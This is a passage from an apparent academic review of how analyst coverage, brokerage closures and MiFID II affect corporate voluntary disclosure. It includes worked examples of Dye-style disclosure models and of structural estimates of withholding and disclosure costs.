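The rule had a large effect on public guidance. In First Call, the commercial database that both teams used, the number of guidance items rose from 735 in the third quarter of 2000 to 1,566 in the first quarter of 2001. Balakrishnan and colleagues interpret this as a move from private to public communication. Measures of voluntary disclosure can therefore mislead, since a company can publish more without telling the market anything that its favoured analysts did not already know.

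The First Call database is also incomplete. Anantharaman and Zhang cite evidence that it recorded a larger share of the guidance from companies with more analysts, so it may have missed more of a company's forecasts after the company lost an analyst. If so, the true increase in guidance was larger than either study found.

Increases in coverage fit the crowding-out explanation less well. If analysts crowd out guidance, companies that gain analysts should give less of it. Anantharaman and Zhang instead found a small, insignificant increase (coefficient 0.053). Among fast-growing companies after the rule change, guidance rose significantly whether they gained analysts (0.100) or lost them (0.213).

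This may be because analysts tend to start covering a company when investors are becoming more interested in it and want to hear more from its managers. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the same explanation for the older finding that companies with many analysts disclose more than companies with few. The evidence for crowding out therefore comes almost entirely from cases where analysts left, and researchers have less reason to expect that companies would stop disclosing if more analysts arrived.

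### More forecasts, but less reliable ones

Investors cannot check an earnings forecast until the company reports its earnings, so the usual assumption that disclosures are truthful may not hold for forecasts. Warren (2021) therefore asked whether the additional forecasts were any good in *Analyst Coverage and Managers' Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*.

Warren extended the list of brokerage closures and mergers to 2012 and compared 901 cases of lost coverage with matched companies. A merger removes an analyst when both brokers covered the same company and the merged firm keeps only one of their analysts. As in the earlier studies, managers issued more forecasts after losing an analyst. But the forecasts became more optimistic and further from the earnings the companies later reported.

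The decline in quality was larger at companies that already had few analysts and at those where institutional investors and auditors were likely to provide less supervision. Some evidence suggests that it was concentrated among companies whose managers were opportunistically selling their own shares and so would benefit from a higher price.

Liquidity recovered less at companies whose forecasts became less reliable. This may help explain why the recovery in the earlier study was only partial. It also means a count of forecasts can overstate how much information companies have replaced.

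Forecasts can be poor for honest reasons. Managers may learn from analysts and forecast less well without them, or the additional forecasts may cover quarters in which earnings were harder to predict. Warren examined whether the optimism could be unintentional and still thought it more likely to be deliberate, but described the evidence for this as circumstantial.

Some of Balakrishnan and colleagues' findings suggest the same thing. Companies that habitually met or beat analysts' expectations, and companies whose reported profits depended heavily on discretionary accounting adjustments, were less likely to issue more forecasts after a closure. If these companies were managing earnings, their managers may have welcomed the reduced attention.

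The two studies differ on which kind of news increased. Balakrishnan and colleagues found an increase only in bad news, while Warren found some evidence of more good news but no increase in bad news. Warren's sample includes mergers, covers four more years, and includes only companies that issued at least one forecast in both the year before and the year after the loss. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and neither study shows which result is right.

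The disagreement matters for the theory. If managers mainly add bad news, they behave like senders whose disclosure threshold has fallen. If they mainly add good news that turns out to be exaggerated, the analyst had been keeping them from overstating their prospects, and a model that assumes truthful disclosure leaves out the main effect.

Warren also examined the forward-looking statements in companies' earnings announcements. After losing an analyst, companies made slightly more of them and worded them a little more positively. Warren found no sign that these changes affected liquidity.

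Christensen, Gomez and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts' Role in Shaping Non-GAAP Reporting*, study another voluntary disclosure, the profit figures that companies calculate by their own rules in addition to the official ones. They too use changes in analyst coverage that had an outside cause. Warren cites their work as evidence that analysts make companies less opportunistic about what they leave out of these figures.

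### Companies that lost every analyst

The closures rarely left a company with no analysts, so they provide little evidence of what happens when analyst scrutiny disappears. Ellul and Panayides (2008), in *Do Financial Analysts Restrain Insiders' Informational Advantage?*, studied 558 US companies that lost all coverage between 1999 and 2003. The companies were small, with a median market value of $54 million. Ellul and Panayides matched each one to a company with similar finances and trading costs that kept its coverage.

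After a firm lost its last analyst, the effective spread, which measures what traders actually pay to buy and later sell a share, rose from about 3.5% of the share price to about 4.7% over 200 days. Trading volume fell by half. Insiders such as directors and executives owned more of the company than before, and their trades became more profitable. Ellul and Panayides conclude that analysts had mostly been publishing existing private information rather than discovering new facts. If so, analysts are more like the leaks in Frenkel and colleagues' model than like independent researchers.

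The effect on spreads is many times larger than the 1.8% that Kelly and Ljungqvist found, but the companies had other problems besides a lack of analysts. Average earnings turned negative about three quarters before the last forecast and stayed negative for five quarters. The number of analysts had been falling for more than a year, and spreads began to widen about eight weeks before the last forecast. Ellul and Panayides suggest that analysts had already signalled they were leaving. Alternatively, traders and analysts may have been reacting to the same bad news.

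They also excluded companies that failed, were delisted or were taken over in the following years. This may make the sample healthier than the full group of companies that lost analyst coverage, and investors at the time could not know which companies would survive. Khorana, Mola and Rau (2009) found that companies that permanently lost all coverage were more likely than similar companies to perform poorly and be delisted afterwards. They interpret this as evidence that analysts know more about a company's risk of failure than the usual public indicators show. If they are right, matching companies on public indicators cannot fully remove differences in their risk of failure.

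The reasons analysts give for dropping a company also don't reliably show whether they left because of bad news. US rules require brokers that drop a company to publish either a final rating or a reason. Charitou, Karamanou and Kopita (2025), in *Discontinuing analyst coverage due to resource reallocation*, found that brokers attributed 86.7% of voluntary departures to reallocating their resources, and concluded that this neutral wording often hides an unfavourable view of the company. A researcher who accepted these explanations would therefore count some analysts with bad news as having left for unrelated reasons.

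This affects the disclosure models too, because most of them assume that a third party publishes whatever it finds. An analyst who drops a company to avoid publishing a low rating is withholding bad news, just as a manager might. Investors who understood this would treat a departure as a bad sign. But the market's initial reaction was no different when the neutral explanation hid a poor outlook, so investors do not seem to have immediately distinguished the two kinds of departure.

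In the 2018 version of their paper, Ellul and Panayides report that the damage depended on whether managers improved the information available about the company. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Ellul and Panayides compared companies that issued more news releases after losing coverage with those that issued the same number or fewer, and found that liquidity deteriorated less at the companies that issued more.

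That result agrees with the study of earnings guidance, but it is weaker evidence that disclosure protects liquidity. Managers chose whether to issue more news, and those with good news had more reason to do so. Better prospects could therefore explain both the additional releases and the better liquidity.

### Other investors who fill the gap

Hedge funds, like managers, respond when analysts leave. *Information Environment, Sophisticated Investors, and Market Efficiency* (Chen, Kelly and Wu, 2017) reports that hedge funds traded the affected companies' shares more aggressively after brokerage closures. Share prices also drifted for longer in the direction of the latest earnings news, which suggests that they absorbed public information more slowly. Private research by hedge funds can replace some of what analysts did, but the funds have no reason to publish it.

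The evidence on large investors in general is mixed. Kelly and Ljungqvist found that institutions increased their holdings by about 1.4% after a company lost one of several analysts, while retail investors sold. Ellul and Panayides found that when companies lost all their analysts, institutions cut their average stake from 23% to 17% over the next five quarters. Institutions may see an advantage in researching a large company that others have stopped following, but may avoid a very small one because its shares are hard to sell.

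A later and broader change came in January 2018, when a European Union law known as MiFID II began to require fund managers to pay for research separately from trading. For many of them, trading commissions had previously covered research. Once research had a visible price, fund managers bought less of it.

According to IR Impact's *More than 300 firms lose sell-side research completely* (2019), researchers found that the law made companies significantly more likely to lose all analyst coverage. The likelihood rose by about 2.6 percentage points, which is 157% of the average rate of 1.65%. The analysts who stopped covering companies tended to have less experience and poorer records, and the ratings of those who remained became more informative.

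The American closures, by contrast, made the remaining analysts' forecasts more biased. The results may differ because a broker that closes its research department removes good and bad analysts alike, whereas European brokers that had to cut spending could keep their best. The number of analysts can therefore be a poor guide to how much outsiders are likely to discover, because a company that loses its weakest analyst may face almost as much scrutiny as before.

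Liquidity still fell in Europe. A-Team Insight describes research that found a decline even after accounting for changes in coverage and for what companies disclosed in response. Fund managers did more of their own research, and their analysts took a larger part in companies' earnings calls. If they kept what they learned to themselves, that alone could have made shares more expensive to trade. But MiFID II also changed the rules on how and where investors trade shares, so some of the decline may be unrelated to research.

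## How the chance of exposure affects the reading of empirical tests

The studies of brokerage closures and of MiFID II measure the number of analysts, but the main disclosure models do not include that number. They include the probability that outsiders publish what the firm knows (g_I), the probability that they publish what the firm does not know (g_U), the penalty for a firm caught withholding (K), and the accuracy of outside evidence that only partly reveals v. One more analyst or reporter can change all four, and these changes can have opposite effects on the firm's own disclosure. A regression of disclosure on coverage estimates only the combined effect.

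In the running example, with v uniform on [0,1] and p = 0.8, we can infer little from that combined effect about what the public learns. The table gives the share of cases in which the firm chooses to disclose, and the share in which v becomes public from either source, before and after coverage arrives.

| What the new coverage does | Firm discloses | Public learns v |
|---|---|---|
| Finds v half the time, whether or not the firm knows it | 55% → 55% | 55% → 78% |
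| Leaks half of what informed firms know | 55% → 51% | 55% → 65% |
| Finds half of what firms have missed | 55% → 60% | 55% → 70% |
| Finds v half the time, and disclosure costs 0.1 | 47% → 36% | 47% → 68% |
| Finds v half the time, and exposure costs the firm 0.1 | 55% → 63% | 55% → 81% |

In the first row, a researcher would estimate a coefficient of exactly zero, although the public learns v far more often. In the fourth row, the coefficient is strongly negative and the public still gains. Neither result would show that scrutiny fails to inform investors. To show that, a researcher would have to measure what investors know, for example from the size of earnings surprises or bid-ask spreads.

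The same ambiguity affects research on whether firms report honestly, because a count of articles or analysts combines two kinds of information that *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) separates. When investors learn more about the firm's business from analysts, the press and other firms' filings, they rely less on the manager's report, so the manager has less reason to bias it. When they learn more from these sources about the manager's incentives to misreport, they respond more strongly to the report, and the bias grows.

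### Telling the mechanisms apart

A researcher cannot tell from the coefficient alone why disclosure changed. The next table lists the models' predictions and the evidence that would help distinguish between them.

| What extra coverage changes | Firm's own disclosure | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find more of what firms already know (m rises) | Falls | Firms stop publishing moderately bad news, especially about trials, accounts and other internal matters |
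| Outsiders find more of what firms have missed (m falls) | Rises | The response appears in news about markets or regulation, even at firms with little risk of lawsuits |
| Firms can leave costly publication to others | Falls | Some good news disappears too, but not where the main cost is that rivals learn a secret |
| Firms caught withholding pay a penalty | Rises | The response is largest at firms exposed to lawsuits, and bad news comes out before the outside report |
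| Buyers can claim damages | Falls | Silent firms sell for more, and the effect weakens where managers also pay personally |
| Outsiders reveal that something is hidden, but not what | Usually rises | The response is largest where outsiders can't value what leaks, and exposed firms soon publish the rest |
| Separate outside evidence becomes more accurate | No change if speaking and silence are both free; falls if disclosure is costly; rises if concealment is | The response grows with the accuracy of the source, even if it never publishes the firm's own information |
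| Public news is due on a known date | Moves later | Firms go quiet before the date and publish after bad public news |

The type of information narrows the choice less than the table may suggest. Coverage of markets and regulation can crowd disclosure in, but more coverage crowds disclosure out if managers and analysts each notice events by chance and sometimes there is no event to notice. This is because analysts are then more likely to find news when the manager has it too. A researcher would need to find out how often analysts report things that managers missed, perhaps by checking which analysts' reports surprised the managers.

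The share of bad news is more useful for identifying costs. When disclosure is free, the firms that change their behaviour always have below-average news. But in the running example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, firms worth between 0.418 and 0.544 stop disclosing once outsiders reveal v half the time, so about a third of the lost disclosures are good news. If coverage reduces announcements of good news as well as bad, firms are probably saving a cost by not disclosing.

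Researchers have to measure skewness separately for each source of news. Frenkel and colleagues predict that coverage makes public news more symmetric, but every kind of coverage in the first table does so, whichever way firms respond. The firm's own announcements are more informative, because the proportion of bad news in them can rise or fall. It is 28% without a third party, 21% when half of all secrets leak, 33% when outsiders find half of what firms have missed, and 36% when there is a penalty. A researcher could therefore compare share returns on days when the firm made an announcement with returns on days when an analyst or newspaper did.

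The timing of disclosure can separate firms that fear exposure from firms that wait for public news. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, firms that wait publish bad news after a public shock. For example, Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) associates a flood of bad company reports with the 2008 market crash. A manager trying to avoid a penalty would have to publish before the outsider did, so monthly or quarterly data may be too coarse to distinguish the two kinds of firms.

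### Coverage responds to disclosure

Analysts prefer companies that give them something to work with. A simple pair of equations shows what this does to a regression. Let D be a firm's disclosure and A its coverage, with

D = b·A + e and A = d·D + u,

where b is the effect of coverage on disclosure, d is the effect of disclosure on coverage, and e and u stand for everything else. If e and u are unrelated, a regression of D on A estimates

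(b·σ_u² + d·σ_e²) / (σ_u² + d²·σ_e²),

where σ_u² and σ_e² are the variances of u and e. Suppose that the true effect b is −0.2, d is 0.5 and the variances are equal. The regression then gives +0.24. Coverage crowds out disclosure, but firms with more analysts disclose more.

Brokerage closures help because they change A only through u, so the change in disclosure divided by the change in coverage is b. But b still combines all the mechanisms in the table, in proportions that depend on which analysts left. Losing an analyst who relied on conversations with management mainly lowers g_I, while losing an industry specialist may mainly lower g_U. An estimate from one set of closures therefore need not apply to another. It is even less likely to apply to the closure of a local newspaper, whose reporters may have been the main threat to firms that broke the law.

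Research on lawsuits has the same difficulty. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski describe one study suggesting that early warnings deter lawsuits and another finding that firms which disclosed early were sued more. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu jointly estimated how the risk of being sued affects disclosure and how disclosure affects that risk. They found that firms at higher risk issued more earnings warnings. They also found some evidence that the warnings lowered the risk, and no evidence that warnings provoke lawsuits.

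### News that someone else published first

Researchers count firms' announcements, but a firm has little reason to announce what an analyst has already reported. Suppose that outsiders publish v first half the time, whether or not the firm knows v, and that firms then say nothing. In the running example, announcements fall from 55 to 28 per hundred cases. A researcher would conclude that outsiders crowd out disclosure, although every firm still uses the threshold of 0.309.

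Counting only the cases in which no outsider had published corrects this mistake, because firms then disclose 55% of the time, as before. The correction doesn't work for leaks. When leaks reveal half of what informed firms know, the cases without a leak contain fewer informed firms, and firms disclose in only 42% of them. The higher threshold accounts for less than 5 points of this 13-point drop, and the rest comes from the change in which cases remain in the sample.

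Outside news also changes which forecasts researchers classify as good or bad news. They usually compare a manager's forecast with the consensus, which is the average or median of analysts' forecasts. If an analyst has already published the bad news, the consensus is lower and the same forecast from the manager no longer counts as bad news.

### Estimating how much silence hides

A silent firm may know nothing or may be withholding bad news, and the frequency of silence alone doesn't show how common each case is. In the lecture slides *Estimating Disclosure Models*, Marinovic (2020) shows how to use Dye's model to separate the two. If v is normally distributed, each value of p implies exactly one frequency of silence, so a researcher can infer p from how often firms are silent and then calculate how often informed firms withhold.

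For example, if firms are silent 41% of the time, p must be 0.8. Informed firms then withhold 26% of their news, and about half of silent firms are hiding news. Marinovic states that the dynamic version of the model makes a strong assumption by treating the manager's forecast as the only source of information. The static calculation also leaves out third parties. The table shows the results when a researcher uses the static calculation even though a third party is present, and counts a firm as silent whenever the firm itself disclosed nothing. The true p is 0.8 throughout.

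| Third party | Firm silent | Estimated p | Estimated share withheld | True share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.80 | 26% | 26% |
| Leaks half of what informed firms know | 47% | 0.75 | 29% | 33% |
| Finds half of what firms have missed | 36% | 0.84 | 23% | 19% |

Firms disclose less when the truth may leak. The calculation attributes part of this extra silence to ignorance, so it understates withholding. When outsiders can find information that firms have missed, it overstates withholding. Both errors are moderate, but they vary with coverage, so a researcher who compared the estimates for well-covered and neglected firms could find a difference in p where there was none.

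Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated a richer model from managers' annual earnings forecasts. They concluded that managers face an obstacle to disclosure, such as having no information, 35% of the time. When informed, managers withhold 17% of the time, and a silent manager has information 24% of the time. These figures are consistent. In 100 cases, managers are uninformed in 35 and withhold in 17% of the other 65, or about 11, so they are silent in about 46 cases and have information in 11 of those.

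With 65% of managers informed, Dye's one-period model with a normal distribution would predict withholding of 34%, twice the estimate. The 2020 model can account for the difference because some of its managers publish bad news for reasons unrelated to the share price. In *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022) explain how to infer the strength of each motive from the data. If managers ignored the share price, good and bad forecasts would be equally common. The more they care about it, the more the distribution of forecasts looks cut off at its lower end.

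Firms that issued a forecast last year are much more likely to issue one this year. The 2020 model also accounts for this persistence, by assuming that a manager who was informed last year is probably informed again. Investors revise their belief about whether the manager will be informed next time after each forecast or silence. But persistence in forecasting can have other causes. *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* attributes part of it to investors who are still learning how profitable a firm is, and estimates that persistence would fall by 17% to 27% if they already knew. Lasting differences in coverage between firms could also make some forecast every year and others never.

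The 2020 model includes analysts only through their consensus forecast, which it subtracts from managers' forecasts and from actual earnings to leave the news that analysts had not anticipated. A manager whose information analysts have already published therefore has nothing left to disclose, and the model treats that manager much like one who had no information. Some of the 35% may be cases in which a third party had already revealed the information. The model also has no outsider who might expose a silent manager before investors set the price, so the errors in the table above can affect its estimates too.

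A later model in the primer by Bertomeu and colleagues includes the analysts' forecast as a separate signal and uses data on about 5,000 firms over an average of five years each. Managers in the model care about future share prices as well as today's. This makes them withhold more, because a manager who discloses shows that he is informed, which will make investors more suspicious if he is silent next year. But the analysts' forecast always arrives before the manager decides whether to disclose, so a manager who stays silent never risks having an analyst reveal the news afterwards.

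The estimates also depend on the data and specification. In an earlier version that used quarterly forecasts, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic estimated that managers withheld between 4.3% and 20.7% of news and faced obstacles to disclosure between 30% and 46% of the time. By their tests, between a third and two thirds of the firms did not behave strategically. They predicted that forecasts would become 2.6% to 13.5% more common if managers stopped withholding for strategic reasons. In the published study, withholding raised investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%, so even its higher estimate implies a small effect on what investors know.

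### Estimating the cost of disclosure

Researchers who think that firms stay silent because disclosure is costly can estimate the cost without assuming a particular distribution of v. Cheynel and Liu (2019), in *A Simple Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, need only the lowest disclosed value, the average disclosed value and the frequency of disclosure. The lowest disclosed value is the threshold, t. Since all firms are worth μ on average, the average value of silent firms is

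P0 = (μ − D·V) / (1 − D),

where D is now the frequency of disclosure and V the average disclosed value. The estimated cost is t − P0. Cheynel and Liu find that it is higher where firms face more competition, which is what a proprietary cost should look like.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that the same data only place limits on p, the probability that a firm is informed. In the running example without a third party or a disclosure cost, firms disclose 55% of the time, so without further assumptions p could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1. Marinovic's calculation gives a single value only because it assumes a normal distribution and no disclosure cost.

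When a third party may reveal the truth, an informed firm's threshold t exceeds the price P0 of a silent firm by (c − g_I·K)/(1 − g_I). The difference t − P0 therefore depends on the chance of exposure g_I and the penalty K, not only on the disclosure cost c. The table applies the method to the running example.

| True situation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Disclosure costs 0.1, no third party | 0.10 |
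| Disclosure costs 0.1, outsiders reveal v half the time | 0.20 |
| Disclosure is free, half of all secrets leak | 0.05 |
| Disclosure is free, outsiders reveal v half the time, exposure costs 0.1 | −0.10 |

In the second row the estimate is double the true cost, because firms free-ride on the outsiders. In the third row the method estimates a cost where there is none, because the researcher's average includes the firms whose bad news leaked, while investors who see no leak pay a higher price. In the last row the threat of a penalty looks like a benefit from disclosure.

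The two 2020-era approaches assume either no cost that varies with the firm's secrets or a clear lowest disclosed value, but actual forecasts have no clear lower limit. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues therefore let the cost vary between firms and estimate its distribution. They use 19,060 firm-years of forecast data from the 2020 study and measure each forecast and earnings figure as a surprise relative to the analysts' consensus. The average forecast is 0.21 standard deviations above the consensus, but many are far below it.

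A researcher can't observe what a silent manager expected. Bertomeu and colleagues use the earnings that the firm later reported instead, since these equal the manager's expectation plus an unpredictable error. They then fit a probit, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no decisions:

Pr(forecast) = Φ(−0.408 + 0.103·earnings surprise).

Good news makes disclosure slightly more likely. A firm whose earnings match the consensus has about a 34% chance of issuing a forecast, compared with 38% if its earnings are one standard deviation higher.

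The weak response leads to large estimated costs. The mean cost is 1.77 standard deviations of the earnings surprise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.48 to 2.06. Costs have a standard deviation of 4.04, while managers' expectations vary far less, with a standard deviation of 0.65. By these figures, about a third of managers have a negative cost, so they would gain from disclosing even if it left the share price unchanged. The estimated price of a silent firm is only 0.11 standard deviations below average.

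This model also has no third party. If outsiders reveal v half the time, whether or not the firm would have disclosed, and exposure carries no penalty, a firm that can avoid the disclosure cost by waiting behaves as though that cost were twice as large. The true mean cost would then be about 0.89 and the true standard deviation about 2.0. A penalty for exposure has the opposite effect because it gives firms more reason to disclose, so the true cost could also be higher than the estimate. The probit can't separate the effect of a low disclosure cost from that of a firm's fear of being caught.

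The estimates also require the cost to be unrelated to v. If the two are allowed to be correlated, many combinations of mean, variance and correlation fit the data equally well, and the data rule out only correlations below about −0.15. Exposure gives a reason to expect a positive correlation, because when the penalty is larger for worse news, firms with bad news gain more from publishing and so have a lower net cost. Bertomeu and colleagues say that solving this problem would typically require an outside source of variation. Brokerage closures could provide it if they changed the chance of exposure without changing the cost of preparing a forecast.

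### What price falls reveal

Another way to detect withholding is to look at share prices when news comes out. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers release good news early but save up bad news, prices will react more strongly when they announce the bad news. According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, they tested this with dividend changes and revisions to managers' forecasts. Prices did react more strongly to bad news, and Kothari and colleagues concluded that managers, on average, delay it.

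The prediction depends on news building up over time. Dye's one-period model gives the opposite result, because managers never volunteer the worst news. In the running example, disclosing a below-average value lowers a firm's price from 0.5 to 0.40 on average, while disclosing an above-average value raises it to 0.75. Kothari and colleagues' test is therefore evidence that managers delay bad news and then release it, but it provides no evidence about bad news that never comes out.

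The reasoning behind the test allows information to reach investors before the announcement, but the test can't identify who released it. Suppose that each piece of news would move the price by 10%, and that managers release half of the good news early and none of the bad. The average reaction is then 5% to good announcements and 10% to bad ones. If analysts also uncover half of the bad news beforehand, both reactions average 5%, and the test finds no delay even though managers behave as before. If analysts, rather than managers, publish good news early, the test can find a delay when managers delay nothing. Greater coverage could thus reduce the measured asymmetry even if managers withhold as much bad news as before.

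Investors may also have other reasons to react strongly to bad news. In a model by Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011), disclosure affects how much the firm invests, because managers who choose badly risk a takeover. Managers with a long-term stake publish very good and very bad news and withhold moderate news. Prices still respond more strongly to the bad news, so this asymmetry does not show that managers withhold bad news in particular.

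Courts face a related problem when investors sue a silent firm after its share price falls. In Dye's model, silence alone lowers the price, from 0.5 to 0.309 in the running example, even though 45% of the silent firms have no information to disclose. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski therefore split the fall into an expected and an unexpected part. The expected part is the gradual decline between two mandatory reports, as investors grow more suspicious of the firm's silence. Any fall below the price expected at the end of that decline is the unexpected part.

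If the price starts at 1, drifts to 0.9 during the silence and drops to 0.7 when the firm reports, 0.1 of the fall was expected and 0.2 was not. Even the 0.2 doesn't prove concealment, because the manager may never have received the information or may have received it too late. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski therefore multiply the unexpected part by a factor below one. They compare this factor with a survey by Janet Alexander in which settlements were typically about 30% of the original claim. A factor of 30% would make the award here 0.06 instead of 0.3.

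Their model also implies that firms facing lawsuits are an unrepresentative sample of firms that withhold bad news. Firms with very bad news disclose it early to avoid damages. Those with moderately bad news stay silent, and investors sue only if the price later falls far enough. Such a fall depends partly on luck and is more common at volatile firms. A researcher who measured concealment by counting lawsuits would therefore find more of it in volatile industries, even if managers everywhere followed similar rules. The researcher would also miss firms that hid bad news and then recovered.

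### Investors who trust silence too much

All the structural estimates assume that investors interpret silence correctly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where senders could reveal their information to receivers or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what senders had withheld.

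Professional investors do get feedback, so the mistake may be smaller in financial markets than in the laboratory. But even a modest amount of trust would change how researchers should read the data. Suppose the price of a silent firm is a weighted average of what sceptical investors would pay and what trusting investors would pay, which is the prior mean. In the running example without a third party, a weight of 29% on the trusting investors raises the threshold from 0.309 to 0.366. If all investors are sceptical, a third party that leaks half of what informed firms know has the same effect.

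Neither the frequency of disclosure nor the distribution of disclosed values can distinguish these two explanations. In both cases, a researcher who assumed that investors are sceptical and that nothing leaks would underestimate how much firms know. By exposing withheld news, newspapers and analysts may also give investors feedback that teaches them to distrust silence. If so, coverage would increase disclosure for a reason that none of the models in the table includes.

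Later share returns could show whether leaks or trusting investors explain the higher threshold. If leaks do, silent firms that nobody has exposed are worth 0.366 on average, and investors who buy them at that price should earn a normal return. If trusting investors do, silent firms are worth only 0.312 on average, and their shares should fall as the truth comes out. Shares of US firms under undisclosed SEC investigation decline slowly, which looks more like the second case.
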